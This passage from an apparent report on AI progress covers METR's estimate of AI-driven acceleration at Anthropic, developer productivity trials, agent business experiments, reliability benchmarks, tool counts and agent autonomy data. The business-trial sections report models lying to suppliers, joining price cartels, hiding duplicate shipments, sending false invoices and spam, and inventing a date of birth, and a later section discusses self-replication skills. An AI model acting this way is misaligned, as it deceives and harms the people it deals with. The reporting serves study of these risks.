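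For some kinds of harm, benchmark scores may be a better guide than performance in office work, where much of what goes wrong comes from unstated wishes about style, quality and fit with other people's code. A criminal breaking into a server doesn't need code that is easy to maintain.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the cause. Four of its researchers worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its report on 5 November. According to extracts in the newsletter thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used for training, records of which staff had contributed to which advances, and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews.

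The main published evidence is a series of scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR judges overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

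Unreleased models affect the result. Anthropic trained three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7 times, and METR attributes the difference to its use of newer internal models. People outside the company, who see only released models, would notice the change later and find it smaller.

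METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of that increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Luisa Rodriguez, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not, in METR's view, explain why it lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI being the main cause, since the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

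Readers cannot check most of the argument for the 80% figure. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence of the redactions. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers speed up too, worsening the risks that worry METR. That is a serious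 reason, but withholding the details protects Anthropic's business as well as the public, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing text the reason covers.

### Anthropic's threshold

The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in a single year. By the time it reaches that pace, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August it reported that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR analysed Anthropic's private numbers and found a factor of 1.97.

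A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the data could not show which side of the line the company was on. METR still thought the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In an earlier report, in February, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and did not think it adequately supported this conclusion.

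Anthropic has since declared the threshold crossed. In an IPO filing described by Rodriguez, the company bases this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models, and says it is evaluating the implications.

### Doubts about the twofold figure

The philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the apparent acceleration in these scores to a one-off jump in ability. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a jump of this kind. A jump partway through a series steepens a line fitted through the later points, even if progress before and after it was no faster than usual. After allowing for the jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR's main reasons for its conclusion were redacted and the scores were only what remained. Nobody outside the two organisations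 can test whether he is right.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much AI contributed. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR, because METR excluded faster growth in training compute but not every other kind of spending. Spending on running AI agents is hard to classify because it is both an extra input and a use of AI in research.

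Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies, since a company that starts behind can gain quickly by adopting methods that others have already found. Its speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR considers this explanation possible, and also accepts that the starting period may have been unusually slow and that an index built from tasks that are easy to grade may exaggerate progress. Another economist, Karthik Tadepalli, set out to challenge the finding with public data but ended up convinced by it.

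Mother Jones raises the question of METR's independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but its work depends on their cooperation, and some of its staff have close friends at those companies. Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, which the co-author declined. METR's updated rules would now require someone in that position to withdraw. These ties matter more than usual because the redactions leave readers relying on METR's word. However, METR twice found fault with Anthropic's risk reports, which a reviewer under the company's influence would not be expected to do.

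The evidence that Anthropic's scores have risen faster is fairly strong, though METR's range fits Ord's figure of 1.4 as well as it fits a figure of 2 or more. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is plausible but depends much more on trust.

OpenAI's figures are less alarming. iXBT reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the industry since late 2024. By the five-point rule, the 80% horizon would double every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch's.

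The 17% is not comparable with METR's 1.9, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while the OpenAI comparison sets one company against the whole industry over an overlapping period. OpenAI notes that its models score higher on its own version of the index than on the original. Both results might be right if Anthropic had been behind and OpenAI had not, but they are a reason not to assume that every leading developer has doubled its pace.

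### How much developers gain

A more direct way to find out whether AI speeds up work is to allow it for some people or tasks and not others. METR ran such a trial in the spring of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they had known for five years on average. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes how each programmer listed work they needed to do anyway, divided into tasks of an hour or two, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of the 246 tasks.

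Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The participants in the study that found a slowdown mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models do speed developers up, but METR could no longer measure the effect reliably with the same method. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk having to work without it. This removed the tasks on which AI was likely to help most, so the raw results probably understated the gain. Many developers had also started to run several agents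 at once, which made the time spent on one task a poor measure of their output.

Using AI agents for research has become normal at OpenAI. By mid-October, more than two thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each calendar day, up from half a day in May. The median researcher's daily agent usage was worth about $2,400 at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used $23,000 or more.

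Heavy use shows that researchers value the agents, but the 2025 trial gives reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much faster they work. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that their best internal model made them around 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

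OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its size, 60% of the team with agents would match the whole team without them, so the agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, but respondents had to weigh the agents against a loss, and the resulting estimate is much nearer to METR's than to a factor of 12.

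Researchers' productivity can also be estimated from the amount of code they produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues that this implies each researcher's effective output has more than doubled. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The estimate also depends on how much code matters to research. In a standard economic model where coding has a weight of one half, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or 2.8. With a weight of one third, output doubles, and with one fifth it rises by about half.

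### Speeding up the people who build the next model

Agents can speed up research without finishing long projects. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks of three hours each, and agents can complete five of them alone. Briefing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes per task. The researcher then spends 3 hours 20 minutes on briefing and checking, and 15 hours on the tasks that the agents failed. The total is 18 hours 20 minutes instead of 30 hours, or 1.6 times as fast. If the failed attempts still save half the effort on those five tasks, the total drops to 10 hours 50 minutes, or 2.8 times as fast.

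In this example, no agent ever does more than three hours' worth of human work, so an evaluator who looked only at long projects would see only failures. OpenAI's success rates and METR's finding at Anthropic can therefore both be true. METR's interviews are consistent with this, as staff said AI was speeding up the work mainly by assisting people rather than by making contributions entirely on its own.

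The example leaves out the parts of research that agents don't speed up. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly, the other half would still limit the gain to a factor of two. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and it names computing power for experiments as another limit. METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence of one that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But METR is not confident in that assessment, and its view changed several times as it received more data.

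Judgement is one of the hard-to-automate parts of research. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing credit and six days to work. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but they soon dropped these on the basis of poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of the budget unspent.

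Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading agents' work, but the way the agents failed is still informative. Working alone, they wasted their best ideas. A human researcher who read the same proposals might have picked out a good one and pursued it properly. One Anthropic researcher told METR that very promising directions had come from people giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked.

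OpenAI's staff describe something similar on a smaller scale. Researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as OpenAI's November update, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Infobae, one researcher's idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in later training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

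Contributions like these are design input, meaning plans, code or experiments that a system supplies and people build or run. Measures of autonomy don't capture most of this input. Codex's suggestion would not raise Codex's time horizon or the rate at which it completes tasks alone, though the suggestion may have improved a model that millions of people use. Anthropic came closer to measuring design input when it estimated that in August Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without a person.

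Agents inside the laboratories also have access and help that they would struggle to get elsewhere. They work on the company's own code and computers, with staff who want them to succeed and will fix failed attempts. Helping to build a better model does no harm by itself, but in the calculation of attempts, access and success, it can raise the success rate of every attempt that later models make, including attempts by people who misuse them.

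The researchers who choose between ideas and check the results are also the main safeguard in this process, but their attention is limited. A researcher running 16 agents at once has half an hour for each in an eight-hour day.

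## Agents left to run for weeks with money and accounts

In some trials, an agent gets a budget, an email account and a goal, and has to carry on for days, months or a simulated year with little help, whereas agents in AI laboratories work next to researchers who can correct them. These trials test persistent action, which means working towards a goal over many steps and through several channels, and continuing after setbacks. A system that acted without a human partner would need this ability to find its own money, accounts and helpers.

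### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests agents by having them run businesses. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and tries to finish with the highest bank balance it can. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. The model searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email and moves stock from a storeroom to the machine. It pays $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model can use notes and reminders to keep track.

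The balances below are averages of several runs from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of the behavior comes from the Arena, a competitive version in which several models run vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
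| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers, rejected cartels |

The gap between the top two scores is about as large as the margin of error Andon Labs gives for Astra's average, so their order is uncertain. Progress has been quick, since Grok 4.3, an earlier model in Grok 4.7's family, finished with $35. The best score has risen roughly linearly, by about $822 a month, whereas METR's time horizons double every few months. The two trends are hard to compare because one vending machine can sell only a limited number of drinks.

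Older models often failed because they trusted people too much. GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have closed, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs finds that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding low prices.

Some newer models get low prices by lying. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and had failed to negotiate a lower price. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.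 In a long run, this is worse than a single lie because the model still acts on its notes months later.

The highest earner didn't lie, so the benchmark doesn't reward dishonesty above everything else. The balance alone doesn't show these differences in conduct.

### Real shops and real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job with a real shop in Project Vend, which began in 2025. A Claude model ran a small vending business for staff at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts that the model at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. For a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer Claude models, improved the tools for tracking stock and customers, and added another agent as chief executive. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that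 the business was now mostly profitable. It thought that procedures such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them had helped a great deal.

That month the *Wall Street Journal* hosted a similar trial in its offices, with one agent running a kiosk and another acting as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000 and was soon ruined. Its purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The newsroom was full of people trying to find the business's weaknesses, and having a second agent in charge was evidently not enough to protect it.

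In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, designed the logo and hired two employees, but forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. Luna then contacted the employees and persuaded one to come in at the last minute.

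The agent, Luna, also found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The shop had lost about $13,000 by then. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, and the $7,500 monthly rent accounts for half of that. People at Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits and legally employ the staff.

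The AI Village, which the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and a goal, and lets the public watch. The first four agents had to choose a charity and raise money for it, and they collected about $2,000 in roughly a month. Agents later organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. The agents often treat invented facts as real. In late 2025, Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, and most contained errors or inventions.

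### Starting a business from nothing

Two shorter trials gave agents more freedom. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven models got $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and it then sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Muse was idle for over 40 consecutive hours. The trial cost about $2,800 in model use and $360 in purchases.

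The company voided the invoices immediately, so nobody lost money to them. But the trial shows an agent can fail completely at its task and still do harm. A benchmark that scored revenue would give all seven models zero, including the ones that bothered hundreds of strangers.

The newest models did a little better in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which had models invent businesses and run them in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email. They could not contact strangers to find customers, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

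| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It requested human help 21 times and applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model to sell steadily, mainly permit reports for builders and funeral programmes. It refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. Neon also completed tasks on its own that the other two had passed to a person. Breaking small rules can therefore make an agent more independent, so a test that rewards independence may favour models that break them.

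GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000 in the simulation, while its successor sold nothing in the real world. The comparison is partly unfair, because three days is very little time to start a business and many human founders would have lost money too. But the simulation leaves out attracting customers, one of the hardest parts of commerce, because its customers come to the machine on their own. In the real trial, all 12 sales came through Google advertisements. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

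### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A business that runs for weeks needs to get the same things right repeatedly. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency on everyday office and household tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits four people or replying to a clinic. Its 100 tasks were derived from more than 10 million requests to personal assistants, and each comes with realistic files, often including outdated or conflicting ones. The team tested twelve models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model could not run in one of the harnesses, which left 53,100 attempts.

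GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, passing 62.5% of single attempts. Given three attempts at each task, it passed at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. So it was reliable on about half of the tasks, failed every time on a quarter, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success, Astra would have passed all three attempts on only 24% of tasks and at least one on 95%. The real figures are much closer together because some tasks are easy for the model and others are too hard for it.

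An attacker can tolerate a failure rate that would ruin a business, provided that failed attempts take little money or effort and don't alert the targets. If an agent has to pay a supplier once a week and makes a serious mistake 5% of the time, it has a 46% chance of making at least one over twelve weeks, assuming the mistakes are independent. An attacker whose method works 5% of the time has the same chance of at least one success across twelve similar targets.

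Price may matter as much as skill to an attacker. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of attempts at about $0.19 each, against $1.10 for Astra, so the same budget buys almost six times as many attempts with Sol. The two models look nearly equal when compared on single attempts, which hides this advantage. The extra attempts help only if the attacker can tell which one worked.

The choice of harness made little difference on average. The five harnesses scored between 42.9% and 45.2% across the models that ran in all of them. For particular models it mattered a great deal, as the results for the two leading models show:

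| Harness | GPT-6 Astra, single attempt | GPT-6 Astra, all three | Claude Fable 5.2, single attempt | Claude Fable 5.2, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 47.7% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| Pi | 65.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% | 48.3% |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 51.3% | 65.3% | 53.0% |
| Codex | 64.7% | 54.7% | 60.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 37.7% | 63.0% | 44.7% |

Astra leads in three harnesses and Fable in two. The harness affects consistency more than success on a single attempt. Between Astra's best and worst harness, the single-attempt success rate differs by 10 percentage points, and the rate of succeeding on all three attempts differs by 17. Testing Astra only in Claude Code would make it seem far less dependable than it can be.

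These scores are strict because a task passes only if the answer meets every criterion. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed, and most of the others failed only because they didn't name the files they used. Without the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Astra's average would rise to 74.7%. The model scored 80% on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI yapay zekanın gündelik insan görevlerindeki başarı sonuçlarını açıkladı*. The two tests use different tasks, but strict marking may explain part of the difference.

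Grading also introduces error. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the AI models being tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of individual criteria. When the team had it grade 40 unchanged answers repeatedly, it both passed and failed six of them. The grader therefore caused some of the inconsistency in the scores, and Astra may be somewhat steadier than 48.8% suggests. Several of the researchers also maintain OpenClaw, one of the harnesses they compared, but its lead over the next three is far too small to matter.

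Koc and colleagues also marked whether agents avoided harmful or prohibited steps. Overall, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one of these safety criteria, compared with 9.4% of Astra's attempts. In a task about freight charges, 40% of answers recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. About one in ten attempts that got everything else right still failed a safety criterion. The true rate may be lower, because human graders confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked, and an answer could also fail some criteria by leaving something out.

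ShellBench results are limited evidence of how an agent would handle weeks of work, because a typical attempt takes one to three minutes and each one starts with a clean set of files. In a real business, a mistaken payment leaves the account and later decisions build on it, so how an agent recovers from mistakes matters as much as how often it makes them.

Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour Minecraft test run by the company Vals AI. GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier system, but then an explosion destroyed its stored equipment and the bed that marked its starting point. For the next several hours, it did little except grow potatoes. This was one run of one game, but a series of short tasks would not have revealed the problem.

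### Keeping itself running

An agent that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be very hard to switch off. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the individual skills this requires, such as obtaining money and computing power. The models' success rate in controlled environments rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, but the institute doubted that they would have succeeded outside those environments.

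One reason to doubt that agents could replicate is that they would have to combine several skills. If replication needed four skills in a row, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed 13% of the time. Real companies also check identities, notice unusual activity and close accounts, which a controlled test may not reproduce. But the models of 2025 were weaker than today's, so the institute's doubt about them may not apply to current models.

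The business trials are evidence about one of these skills, earning enough to pay for computing power. A simulated year of Vending-Bench costs $810 to run with GPT-6 Astra, a small fraction of the model's simulated earnings. In the real world, the seven agents at Bottleneck Labs used about $2,800 of computing and earned nothing. The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' trial took in $826 and spent about $3,570, not counting the cost of running the models. On this evidence, current agents could not support themselves through honest trade for long. The trials are much weaker evidence about whether a system could support itself with stolen money or computers, since it would not need business income.

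### Intelligence and power

The gap between what these models can solve and what they achieve in business relates to a wider dispute about intelligence and power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that people who worry about AI often confuse the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas with skill at abstract problems. He argues that the first definition of intelligence would make Stalin one of the most intelligent people who ever lived, while under the second the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since physicists do not run the world.

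Patel thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although Britain gained enormously from having many people like him. So training models to be good at valuable tasks such as coding does not necessarily make any one of them powerful. Patel still sees a danger in AI, because he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means. He thinks this is more likely than a single system outwitting humanity.

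His examples are weaker evidence about intelligence than they seem. Almost everyone who reaches high office is at least fairly capable, so comparing leaders is a poor way to judge how much ability helps a person get there. The essay is more convincing about what ability cannot replace, and the trials support it on this point. Models that solve hard technical problems found hardly any customers, even with bank accounts, cards and websites. Luna's achievements in San Francisco depended on Andon Labs' lease, credit and legal standing, and the same model could not have hired anyone without them.

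A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that comparing AI with individual people is misleading. Thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could pursue shared goals together, so they should be compared with an organisation. Copies would not need to build trust as strangers do. Vending-Bench offers some support for this, as Claude Opus 5 took part in price cartels in every Arena game, although the models were competing and each was scored on its own balance.

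Copies also share the same weaknesses. Three attempts by GPT-6 Astra at a ShellBench task are in effect three copies working separately, and all three failed on a quarter of the tasks. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the agent acting as chief executive did not prevent the one running the shop from failing. Copies that divide up the work and check each other could do better, and the laboratories already run many agents in parallel. But the trials with money and customers have mostly tested one agent or a handful, so they provide little evidence about how thousands would perform.

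AI systems can gain authority because people give it to them. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post, argues that the capability to monitor is strategic action in the real world, which includes predicting people, persuading them, delegating work and gathering resources over years. An AI that cannot do a physical task can pay or persuade someone who can. The author is especially worried about agents built to act as chief executives, generals or presidents. A commenter objects that such an agent would achieve little without resources. The author agrees, because the post's definition of this capability covers an agent's actual position as well as its skill.

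The trials suggest that people readily hand over authority to agents, even when the results so far are mixed. Andon Labs gave Luna a budget and staff a few months after the kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* had failed, though the shop at Anthropic was mostly profitable by then. Felix Johnson, one of the employees, took the job after Luna told him he would not speak to a human during the hiring process. Outside such experiments, Meta says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up its Muse assistant within six weeks, and that many connected their email and calendars.

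So far, people can also take this authority back. Andon Labs monitors the shop, pays the employees regardless of what the agent decides, and can cancel the credit card. A company that had let an agent hire its staff, choose its suppliers and keep its accounts for several years would find it much harder to take back authority, even if the agent were no more capable than Luna.

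## What deployed agents are connected to

Luna could hire staff and pay painters because Andon Labs had given it a corporate credit card and ways to phone and email people. Capability tests estimate only the success rate in the calculation of attempts, access and success, so access needs to be measured separately. Researchers can do this by recording which tools agents have, what those tools can change and how often a person checks the agents' work.

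### Counting the tools

A tool is a function a model can call, for example to read a file or send a message. Developers publish many tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to software. An MCP server is a small program that provides agents with a set of tools, usually for one service or one kind of environment.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the Smithery registry for public MCP servers and found 73,338 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked which were actual MCP servers with clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, covering November 2024 to February 2026.

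The same model sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, a bank balance or a drone's course. Fourteen people with machine learning degrees each classified 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and their answers matched the model's 81% of the time.

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
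|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the published tools only read data, but nearly two thirds of downloads were of tools that take actions. Their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools made by registered companies. The table's figure for the whole period is close to the final share because downloads grew more than a hundredfold, so most of them came in the last few months.

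These shares are approximate. Stein had download counts for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download does not show that an agent ever called the tool. Stein also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so installing a browser server with 20 tools for clicking and typing counts 20 times as much as installing a server with a single search tool. Some of the rise in action tools could therefore come from how developers divide their software into tools.

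Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code. They make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved the ability to act. People agreed with the model less often on this classification, 72% of the time. General-purpose tools make a list of tools less informative, because an agent can use a browser to pay a bill, open an account or download malware, while a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has one obvious use.

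Stein estimated the stakes by matching the tools to occupations and using a US survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as managing computer systems. Finance is the main exception, with far more tools than other high-stakes occupations. A few servers cover medication management, tax filing, drone navigation and legal documents. The ratings apply to whole occupations, but a tool may do only a minor part of the work. The medical tools, for example, can process images but cannot authorise prescriptions.

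The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, roughly in line with the 36-fold growth in the total number of public tools. These counts are lower bounds because companies also build private tools, which may well include the most consequential ones.

### How long agents run before a person steps in

An agent that can send payments may still need a person's approval for each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much supervision agents get. It uses whole sessions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and nearly a million individual tool calls made by customers' agents. Most of the data come from late 2025 and early 2026.

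In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

Anthropic contrasts these times with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. The contrast is weak evidence, as the company partly acknowledges, because METR's figure measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. A better argument is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that turn length depended on users' trust and product design as well as the models' ability.

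Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That works well for code, which a user can test and correct, but interrupting an agent can't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

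Across customers' agents, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes labeled a person as involved when no one was, so the true share is probably lower than 73%. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to spot.

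Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is compatible with the large share of action tools in Stein's data because most actions, such as editing a file, can be undone. But if every call were equally likely to be irreversible, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one that was. More likely, a few agents make many irreversible calls and most make none. Coding agents also make up much of the sample, and their many small edits may lower the overall share.

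Claude also rated the risk and autonomy of groups of similar calls from 1 to 10. Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, while moving containers of sodium metal in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The riskiest group among the published examples, which involved hidden code for stealing access keys, scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. Anthropic suspects that many of these cases were security tests, and it cannot tell whether the trades really took place. The data are also going out of date quickly. Anthropic later reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

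### Scales for agents

Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers still have no standard definition of an agent. The scales researchers have proposed also measure different things. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) list four characteristics that make a system more of an agent: the extent to which it can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), acts as though it were pursuing a measurable objective (goal-directedness), makes decisions that build on one another over time (long-term planning), and affects the world without a person in between (directness of impact).

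*The AI Agent Index* (2025) illustrates directness with computer crime. A chatbot can write malicious code that a person then runs, whereas an agent can break into a website on its own. Directness matters because each person in between might refuse or notice a mistake. However, directness is a poor measure of potential harm, since a weapon design has no direct impact until somebody builds the weapon.

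*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its environment, goal complexity is how complex a goal it can break down and pursue, and generality is the range of roles and tasks it can handle. Together the four ratings form a profile. A trading program may have high autonomy and efficacy but low generality, while a research assistant that can only search the web has low efficacy but high generality. Their ratings could add up to the same total, even though only the trading program can lose someone's savings by itself.

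*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
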